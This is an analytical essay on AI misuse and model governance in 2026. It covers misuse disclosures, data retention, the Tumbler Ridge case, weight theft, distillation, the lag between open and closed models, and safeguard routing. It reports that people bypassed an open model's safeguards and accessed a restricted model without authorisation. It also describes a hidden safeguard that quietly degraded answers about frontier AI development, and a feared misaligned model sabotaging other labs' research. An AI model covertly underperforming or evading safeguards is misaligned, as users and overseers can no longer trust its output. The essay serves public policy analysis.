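Ten months later, that campaign's operating model had spread to criminals and lone individuals, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. In one case, suspected Russian spies targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine, and took more than 300,000 identity records from a government agency in North Africa. In another, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

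Some of these attacks moved faster than human reviewers are likely to. One went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A provider that reviewed flagged accounts the next morning would be too late to stop such an attack, though its review would help the investigation.

The ShinyHunters case also shows a weakness in judging users by their accounts. The attackers stole API keys, the credentials that let software use an AI model, and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. An attacker with a stolen key at first looks to the provider like an established customer, and banning the account also cuts off the customer whose key was stolen.

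Reports like these include only the misuse a company has found. If a provider discloses 20 operations, it may have caught 20 out of 21 or 20 out of 200, and a rise from one report to the next could mean more misuse or better detection. Anthropic also selects cases that are notable or new, so they do not show what typical misuse looks like. It found no malicious use of Fable or its less restricted counterpart, Mythos, apart from one case of distillation. That is encouraging, but Fable was released less than three months before the reporting period ended, and its most careful abusers would be the hardest to find.

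Outsiders can check little of this because the provider holds the logs. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who accused the press of repeating Anthropic's unverifiable statements without question. The accusation is partly fair, but some details can be compared with other evidence. For example, Anthropic notes that Microsoft's security researchers had described the Russian group's method of attacking hotel guests two months earlier. Victims and security firms could provide more such checks if providers routinely shared their findings with them.

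Anthropic also sees only what happens on Claude. A person it bans can switch to another provider or run an open-weight model on a private machine. Free software now reproduces much of the tooling that the 2025 group built for itself. Bans therefore matter most while the banned user has no equally good alternative.

### The 30-day rule

A provider can't search for misuse in records it doesn't keep. Before June 2026, some businesses used Claude under zero data retention agreements similar to OpenAI's. On June 9, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and began requiring 30 days of data retention for both and for later models of similar ability. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six models, up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

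The rule also applies when customers reach the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Amazon, for example, blocks requests to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unless the customer has agreed to share data. Anthropic deletes the records after 30 days unless it is investigating them or has a legal duty to keep them. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic uses the records to counter malicious activity and not to train new models. People with ordinary consumer accounts noticed no difference, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

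A month is long enough to cover the three weeks for which the ShinyHunters affiliates used a stolen key, and one day's logs would have shown much less. So the reason Anthropic gives is sound. The objections concern who bears the cost:

- **Contracts.** Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements that businesses had already negotiated. Those businesses may have made similar promises to their own clients.
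- **Scope.** A commenter under lebovic's forum post *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* pointed out that a programming agent reads most of the software it works on, so Anthropic could end up holding a company's entire codebase. The same commenter disliked the exceptions, which make 30 days a minimum.
- **Privacy law.** CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* also mentions the requirements of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law.
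- **Competition.** Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the policy an "unforced error", since OpenAI and other rivals had kept zero retention.

Anthropic retreated at the end of August, announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that stores the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. It planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn. Until then, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. CX Today's headline overstates the change, because 30-day retention remains the default and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption. Anthropic's filters also still check exempt customers' requests as they arrive.

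The exemption gives up some safety. Anthropic presumably grants it to organisations it trusts, but if a thief steals a trusted organisation's key, Anthropic cannot search that account's past requests. Customer-held storage would be a better compromise if automated checks can still search the data there promptly. Anthropic says this system will protect privacy as well as zero retention does while remaining state-of-the-art at preventing misuse, but outsiders can test that only once customers have used it for a while.

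Retention also creates records that governments and courts can demand. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' accounts and disclosed data in response to 62 of them, affecting 84 accounts. It also received 224 requests for details such as names and payment information, and complied with 146. The requests came through legal process such as search warrants, and their number is small for a service with hundreds of millions of users. But people tell chatbots things they would not post in public, and a company can be made to hand over those conversations if it has not deleted them.

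### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a local secondary school, and then herself, DW reports. Another 27 people were injured. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), set out the company's version in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system flagged the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then banned it but did not tell the police, because they did not see "credible and imminent planning" of violence. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for spotting returning users had missed. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, refers to "various accounts".

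Other accounts suggest that the decision was close. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit it filed in California in September that the reviewers recommended a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that OpenAI's leaders overruled them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested that allegation.

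OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. The company says it has made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention a target, a method and a date in the chat. It says it would refer the same account today. It also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

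Victims and their families have sued OpenAI too, and Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports 30 further suits by witnesses after mediation broke down. In early December a federal judge in California refused to keep the attacker's conversations sealed, apart from narrow redactions. The judge rejected OpenAI's argument that a federal communications privacy law covered the accounts, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The public interest in these records is obvious, but the ruling also shows that chats a provider keeps may become evidence.

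On December 7, OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports the company's argument that it does not share a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. The distinction has some merit, because a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge such threats, but it is weaker once employees have read the conversations and discussed calling the police.

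OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. It offers these figures in its defence, but so many refusals are also the sort of pattern that monitoring is meant to detect. Whether they show a failure of monitoring depends largely on how many came before the ban and how many came from the account that OpenAI overlooked.

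### Whether the law should require referral

Canada's main legislative response is Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026. Companies running large chatbot services would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour, publish safety plans and take emergency measures in a crisis, according to a law firm's summary, Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026). A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce these duties, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater. But the bill would not require companies to report violent content to the police. British Columbia had asked for this requirement, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained about the omission in Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

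The case for a legal duty to report begins with the provider, which may be the only one who knows about a dangerous conversation. Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, told reporters that the police are "currently blind" to such conversations, paNOW reports. Without a law, each company sets its own threshold for reporting and can change it without telling anyone. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, point out that OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's chats several times. OpenAI has admitted that it would now refer the account, which is evidence that the decision depended heavily on the company's own policy. Banning an account without referring it may leave everyone worse informed, since the company can no longer monitor the account and the police never hear of it.

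The argument against such a law is that it would also affect innocent people. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, says in the Lethbridge Herald's *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". If a service with 500 million users wrongly reported just one in 100,000 to the police, 5,000 innocent people would be affected. Those errors would do far more harm than a filter's mistakes, which usually just leave someone with a weaker answer. According to Seek Your Sounds, OpenAI cites the distress of an unexpected police visit as a reason for restraint, but large fines would push companies to report whenever they were in doubt.

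Users might also stop confiding violent thoughts to a service that could report them, even when the service might have steered them towards help. Others would move to an open-weight model on their own computer, where no provider could report anything. The Logic notes that regulating chatbots means dealing with more intimate material than regulating social media. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's effect on rights, explains that under the constitution a law authorising a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. A law that made companies report their users on a large scale could be hard to defend by that standard.

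Laidlaw favours a narrow law that protects privacy but requires companies to tell the police when they are deeply concerned about someone's safety. This seems the best of the options, but it leaves open the hardest question, which is how to word the threshold for reporting. If Parliament had copied OpenAI's old threshold of credible and imminent planning into law, OpenAI could have made the same decision in June 2025 and complied. The wording therefore matters more than whether reporting is compulsory. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national threshold.

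A post on michaelgeist.ca (2026) instead proposes a law that would make companies disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. The two ideas are compatible. If companies had to record cases in which reviewers considered a referral and decided against it, a regulator could check whether the threshold was working, without the police receiving every name.

Nobody knows whether a call in June 2025 would have prevented an attack the following February. This weakens the province's claim that one call could have prevented it, but it is little reason not to make the call. Parliament can still add a duty to report. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) expects the committee studying the bill to turn to amendments in the new year, though the government has a majority and can reject any it dislikes.

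## How long closure keeps a capability out of other hands

Banning an attacker achieves little if they can get an equally capable model elsewhere. Outsiders can acquire a closed model's abilities in four ways.

| Route | What the outsider gets | What the provider can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized use | Answers from the provider's own copy of the model | Cut off the access once it notices |
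| Theft of the weights | The model itself, without the filters around it | Nothing that affects the stolen copy |
| Distillation | A different model with some of the same abilities | Ban the accounts, but not recall the answers |
| Independent development | A different model that is about as capable | Nothing |

In the simple model of irreversibility, *L* is the number of months before an equally capable model becomes available elsewhere. The fastest route to such a model determines *L*, but that route may not be open to everyone. A government that stole the weights would probably keep them secret, so other attackers would still have to wait. The wait ends for everyone once a developer publishes an equally capable model.

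### Unauthorized use of Mythos Preview

Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, and offered it to a little over 40 technology firms and other institutions for defensive work under a program called Project Glasswing. But outsiders in a private Discord group told Bloomberg that they had been using the model since April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced it (Tech Brew, 2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group had not used the model for cyberattacks, but still had access when Bloomberg reported the story about two weeks later.

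Anthropic said it was investigating a report that a group had gained access through a vendor's systems, and that it had no evidence its own systems were affected. It is harder to establish that the group behaved well, because much of the public account comes from the group itself.

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* attributes the unauthorized access to reliance on vendors' systems instead of technical controls. A restricted release depends on the security of every participating organisation. If each of 40 organisations had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in during a given month, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 33%. Still, this kind of leak is the least serious of the four. Nothing in the reports suggests that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could end the group's access once it found out.

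### Theft of the weights

In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed five levels of protection against theft. Each level describes the strongest attackers that a company at that level could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
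| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable state organisations in their highest-priority operations |

A company at level 3 could thus expect to keep out a criminal gang, but not an intelligence service that badly wanted the model. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy proposals that weights are valuable targets for well-resourced state actors, the attackers at levels 4 and 5. The proposals would require leading developers to protect their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, and to test their defences regularly. Developers would describe their security publicly only in general terms and give details to a government agency on request. Some secrecy is reasonable because details could help an attacker, but the public would be unable to check a company's claim to have reached a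 given level. Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model, partly to protect the weights, suggests that it does not consider its present security good enough for that model.

The damage from theft depends partly on how soon an open model would have arrived anyway. Suppose one would arrive in six months and the chance of theft in each month is *p*. The thief's expected wait for the capability, in months, is then the sum of (1 − *p*)ᵏ from *k* = 1 to 6. That is about five months if *p* is 5% and about three if *p* is 20%, compared with six if there were no theft. Better security is therefore worth most to a company with a long lead.

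### Why answers carry ability

Training adjusts a language model's weights so that it better predicts the next token in example text. In distillation, the examples are another model's answers. If an answer to request *x* consists of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training reduces the sum of −log *p*(*y*ₖ | *x*, *y*₁…*y*ₖ₋₁), where *p* is the probability the new model gives each token, given the request and the tokens before it. As the sum falls, the new model becomes more likely to produce the same answer. With enough varied examples, it can also learn to answer similar requests it was not trained on.

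A strong model's answers are better training material than most web text because they are more often correct and may show the steps of a solution. A model trained on them does not need the strong model's weights, since very different weights can produce similar answers. A strong model can also grade a weaker one's attempts. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions.

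Someone who distills a model can copy only the abilities that appear in the answers they collect. But even harmless answers can help train a less guarded model, because the new model learns skill at an ordinary task such as programming without learning the original's safeguards.

### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

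| Company | Exchanges | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and rewording politically sensitive requests to suit censors |
| Moonshot AI, maker of Kimi | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, using software tools, and understanding images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using software tools |

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. Anthropic caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still collecting answers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company can thus start distilling a new model almost as soon as the provider offers it.

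The White House similarly accused China of industrial-scale distillation in April, MeriTalk reports, and a congressional investigation followed within days. Fortune questioned where illicit distillation ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate training method, so its complaint is strongest on the fraudulent accounts and the breach of its terms.

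Anthropic also claims that the rapid progress of such companies depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The published figures are not enough to establish this. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, all three campaigns together would have yielded about 16 billion tokens, while developers train large models on trillions. Distillation on this scale looks more like a late stage of training for a model that its developer has already trained at great expense, though small amounts of good data can still matter a great deal at that stage. Anthropic also has an interest in making this claim, because it competes with these companies and uses the episode to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

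Evidence from the models themselves is suggestive at best. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, called Moonshot's July model "somewhat distilled" and thought it probably did better on benchmarks than in practical work. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 trailed American models by so much at exploiting software flaws. That would make sense if the American models' filters blocked the answers needed to distill this skill.

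Banning accounts helps only partly, because new accounts replace the banned ones and the distiller keeps the answers it already has. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect the pattern and shares information with other AI companies and cloud providers. It is also developing ways to make its answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers, although customers may find it hard to tell whether it has succeeded.

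### How researchers measure the lag

Developers can also build equally capable models themselves, with or without distillation. Researchers estimate how long this takes by comparing the release dates of an open model and the most recent closed model it can match.

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single index of general ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses this index to measure the lag for each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. It takes the best open model available that day and counts the time since the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one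 in at least 5% of them. The average lag was four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

CAISI uses a statistical method based on item response theory, which researchers also use to score school exams. It estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, so that solving a hard task counts for more than solving an easy one. On the resulting scale, a lead of *d* points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(*d*/400). If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead would solve it about 91% of the time.

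In May, CAISI (2026) found that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, had general abilities similar to those of a closed model from the previous December. In cybersecurity, it was comparable to a closed model from February.

The UK's AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on multi-step attacks against simulated computer networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on the long attacks. AISI gives less weight to the second figure because it had fewer networks than tasks to test on. In 2025 it had measured a lag of six to ten months. By October 2026, Z.AI had published GLM-5.3. *Open-weight models trail closed models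 in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) ranks it as the best open model on Epoch's separate index of cyber ability.

| Researchers | Open model | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
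| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of catching up. Edwards and Emberson report that their four-month estimate would rise to six months if an open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. CAISI's comparison also implies six months for GLM-5.2. CAISI's eight-month estimate describes one model, whereas Edwards and Emberson always used the best open model at the time.

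The measured lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts it at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Edwards and Emberson think this may be because developers of open models tune them harder for public benchmarks. Private tests are probably the better guide here, because someone planning to misuse a model cares about what it can do in practice.

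Different abilities also spread at different speeds. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that it beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding. But a week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of exploit on any of 41 software flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

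Even within cybersecurity, the gap depends on the task. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 outscored Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws, by 84.5% to 83.8%, but trailed it at building working exploits, by 54.4% to 78.0%. Anyone deciding whether to keep a model closed should therefore measure the lag for the ability that makes the model dangerous.

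All these studies compare models that testers can access. Edwards and Emberson point out that closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest models, so the true gap between the companies may be larger. A month's lag also represents more progress than it used to. If Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, six months of progress today equals about a year at the old pace.

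### American companies and Chinese models

American companies are already using the open alternatives. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a report on the investigation of Chinese models they began in April (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees had requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairs found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy, from start-ups to very large firms, but that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from.

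The chairs attribute this adoption to low prices, easy customization and performance close to that of the best American systems. They say the United States has no open-weight competitor at the price and performance customers want. A business sorting customer complaints does not need the best model. For such work *L* may already be zero, and a provider that keeps its model closed mainly loses the customer.

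The chairs compare the trend to the spread of network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove. They suspect a strategy to create dependence on Chinese technology. They say the terms are already changing, citing new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Companies could keep the copies they have but might not get improved versions.

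The report also says that the assumption that Chinese models remain "safely six months behind" no longer holds in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. This suggests a larger change than the measurements show. The chairs' main example comes from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work with Anthropic. They found that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview had been five months earlier. Five months is only slightly shorter than Lee and Barry's six to seven. The stronger objection is to the word "safely", since nobody has shown that a six-month lag would be safe.

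Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude with its safeguards on, though this comparison comes from a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer. Stronger refusals would have added only limited protection, since anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing, by the chairs' estimate.

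### What a few months can buy

With fairly strong safeguards (*q* = 0.2) and repairs within a month (*t* = 1), *h*(*L* − *qt*) comes to 3.8 months of avoided misuse if the lag is four months, and 7.8 if it is eight. In this case the length of the lag matters far more than the speed of repair, since fixing the safeguards in two weeks instead of a month would add only 0.1 months. A provider whose safeguards let through 80% of the harm and who never repairs them would avoid only 0.8 months of misuse with a four-month lag and 1.6 with an eight-month lag.

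Mythos Preview is the clearest example of what defenders can do with the time that closure gives them. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before similarly capable models reached attackers. Z.AI did something similar on a smaller scale before it published GLM-5.3's weights. eWeek reports that when Z.AI announced the model, it released a record of 2,436 vulnerabilities found in 269 open-source projects.

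After a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix, and users have to install it. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) examines fixes for the Firefox browser that its developers had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each. A head start cannot close the gap between publishing a fix and getting it to users, because developers will go on publishing fixes after the head start ends. To close it, they would have to get updates to users faster.

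Defenders may also run short of skilled people before they run short of time. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a burst of critical vulnerability disclosures that became known as "Black October". The Wall Street Journal reported that it had strained the people who respond to such emergencies. Lambert thinks the strain "seems like the system working", since more people are now repairing the internet's software. That is a fair reading, but the strain also means that a longer delay would help only if there were enough people to make repairs during it.

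In June, Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that it was no longer possible to limit powerful hacking abilities to benign users. This was premature for the hardest tasks, as Kimi K3's failures in July showed, but it was much closer to the truth by the end of September. A delay of one summer was still useful to defenders who could patch their systems in that time.

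Other defenders need much longer. Anthropic recommends replacing outdated software in critical infrastructure, and a hospital or water company is unlikely to manage that in five months. Keeping the best American model closed also does not stop attacks that weaker models can support. The House chairs cite public reports that an attacker breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October with a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model, although DeepSeek's models trailed the frontier by months.

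Once an open model catches up, it may also be much cheaper to use. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the cost of one run with Claude. The monthly harm after *L* could therefore exceed the *h* that the provider avoided by waiting.

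AISI cautions that its results do not apply outside cybersecurity. That leaves the argument for closing models with dangerous biological abilities without an estimate of how long open models would take to match those abilities. An estimate of the lag in general ability is a poor substitute, because an open model could be behind on most tasks and still give good advice about a virus.

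## Whether users and testers can tell what they are served

Every estimate of the lag between open and closed models depends on testers knowing which closed model answered their questions. Testers can be sure which open-weight model they are using because they run the copy themselves. With a hosted model, they receive only text and a label written by the provider.

Users cannot see which model ran, what system prompt the provider added or which classifiers screened the request. Asking the model for its name is unreliable, because the answer comes from its training or its system prompt, and either may be out of date. Comparing answers helps little, because most models choose their words partly at random, so one model can give different answers to the same question, and different models can also give nearly the same answer.

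*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a paper on auditing AI services, describes how a dishonest provider could bill customers for Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, while secretly running the 70B version. The 70B version is about a sixth of the size and much cheaper to operate. Customers can also misjudge what they are getting from an honest provider, because the system behind a model's name keeps changing.

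### One name, changing behavior

The day after Claude Fable 5 came out, a journalist writing for Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and was switched to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Fable was answering the question normally by the time the journalist's article came out, titled *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

Larger changes followed when Fable went offline in June and returned on July 1 with an extra cybersecurity classifier. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks the jailbreak that led to the US government's export controls in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, ran its benchmarks before and after the change and published the results in *Fable 5 is back.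 Here's what changed*.

| Mercor's test | Fable 5 in June | Fable 5 after its return |
|---|---|---|
| Software: connecting systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Software: diagnosing faults from operating data | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Professional services work | 43.6% | 43.3% |

A consultant would not have noticed a change, but an engineer looking for the cause of a crash would have found Fable much worse. Mercor attributes the drop to requests that the classifier diverted to Opus. That is plausible, but Opus scored 45.3% on the software tests overall. If it did equally well on the diverted tasks, it would have had to handle about half of the software tasks to explain the whole drop. Outsiders cannot rule out that Anthropic changed something else at the same time.

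In August, by contrast, Anthropic loosened the biology filter, again without changing the model's name, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A medical student and a programmer could therefore have disagreed about whether Fable got better or worse over the summer, each correctly describing how it handled their own work.

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou had documented this kind of drift three years earlier, in 2023, when they compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%. They could make the comparison because OpenAI offered both versions under dated names. A dated name helps less if it covers only the weights and the provider can still change the classifiers around them.

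A score can also change when the model has not. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 at launch but listed it at 62 in September. The drop may reflect changes to the company's index rather than to Fable.

### The hidden safeguard of June 2026

Anthropic announced most of Fable's restrictions and showed users a notice when one applied. But on page 13 of the 319-page system card published with the model on June 9, it disclosed that Fable would also give less effective help with developing frontier language models, and that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". The examples it gave of such work were the systems that prepare and run large-scale training, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the original.

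According to the original card, only requests about frontier development got the hidden treatment. Attempts at distillation, which Anthropic also restricts, led to a visible fallback, as did requests about cybersecurity and biology. The card also says that Fable itself would answer the frontier development requests, but less well. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* instead describes Fable as quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model.

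Anthropic listed three ways to do this:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives.
- **Steering vectors** shift the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction while it works.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** retrains a small set of added or selected weights.

In the card's section on the model's welfare, Anthropic reports that early prototypes of this caused repeated failures of reasoning and apparent distress. It reports no such increase in distress from the version it launched.

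Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It could still affect a large share of some customers' requests. If the affected organisations made up 0.1% of customers and sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would have weakened about 30% of their requests. The true share was probably lower, since companies that build AI tend to be heavy users.

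### The objection and the apology

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, objected on the day of the launch in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to filter requests about biology and cybersecurity, even clumsily, because it told users when it did so. But Lambert called a model "categorically misaligned" if it "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me". Lambert asked why Anthropic had not used another visible classifier, and suspected that the company wanted to protect its market position. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called the policy "shockingly hostile". Other critics feared that the policy would prevent academics from measuring the model or using it for research in the public interest.

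Anthropic backed down late on June 10, telling Wired that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologizing. It said flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, and API customers would get a reason for each refusal. The company revised the system card on June 11 and recorded the change in a list at the front.

Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Lambert added a note saying that the quick reversal did not fully restore trust.

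### Whether secrecy was justified

Anthropic explained that people can probe visible safeguards. When a notice shows that a request has triggered one, users can reword the request until the notice disappears. To withstand this, a visible filter has to block a wide range of requests similar to the forbidden ones, and Anthropic warned that its new filter would wrongly block more requests. A hidden safeguard can be narrower because users do not know when they have triggered it. Anthropic also said that hiding the safeguard let it release Fable sooner.

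The reasoning is sound, and secrecy is also unusually effective in this field because an engineer may not discover that advice on training a model was poor until an expensive training run has failed. But the reasoning is incomplete, because an innocent researcher whom the safeguard affected by mistake would lose the same time and money, and would not know to appeal or try another model.

Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a hidden safeguard affecting only 0.03% of requests, Anthropic's estimate, is worse than openly downgrading 0.3% of them if it leaves users wondering on 3% of requests whether Anthropic has sabotaged the answer. Suppose one answer in ten disappoints for ordinary reasons. At Anthropic's estimated rate, the safeguard would account for only about one disappointing answer in 330. Users would be wrong to suspect nearly all of these answers, but they could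 not identify the ones the safeguard had affected.

Anthropic also had other defences against probing, such as its new 30-day logs. It already relied on visible filters for biological weapons, where a successful evasion could do far more harm. Mowshowitz reports that the main targets were foreign adversaries, whom account bans barely slow down, so it is understandable that Anthropic wanted something stronger. But the secrecy would probably have harmed honest users more than the best-resourced rivals, because the announcement in the system card gave those adversaries a reason to check Fable's answers against another model's.

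Mowshowitz adds that every AI company makes its models worse at some things without telling users, for instance by training them to avoid sexual or violent material. But training changes the model for everyone, so a tester can measure the result, whereas a safeguard that acts on selected requests may affect a customer's questions and not the tester's.

The hidden safeguard could also have obscured a danger that Anthropic raises in the same system card, which is that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers. An outside researcher who received subtly bad advice from Fable could not have told whether the safeguard or misalignment had caused it. For this reason alone, Anthropic was right to drop the safeguard.

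### Testing a model that hands work to another

When fallback is visible, testers can see that Fable has not answered, but they still have to decide how to score the result. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, describes how four organisations dealt with this in June.

| Tester | Treatment of blocked requests | Result for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Counted Opus 4.8's answers as Fable's | First place, with 64.9 points |
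| Vals AI | Published scores with and without Opus's answers | On GPQA Diamond, 93.18% with them and 55.56% without |
| Agents' Last Exam | Scored the tasks Fable did alone separately | 22.8% alone, 17.6% where Opus took over, 22.0% overall |
| ARC Prize | Declined to run its verified tests | None at launch |

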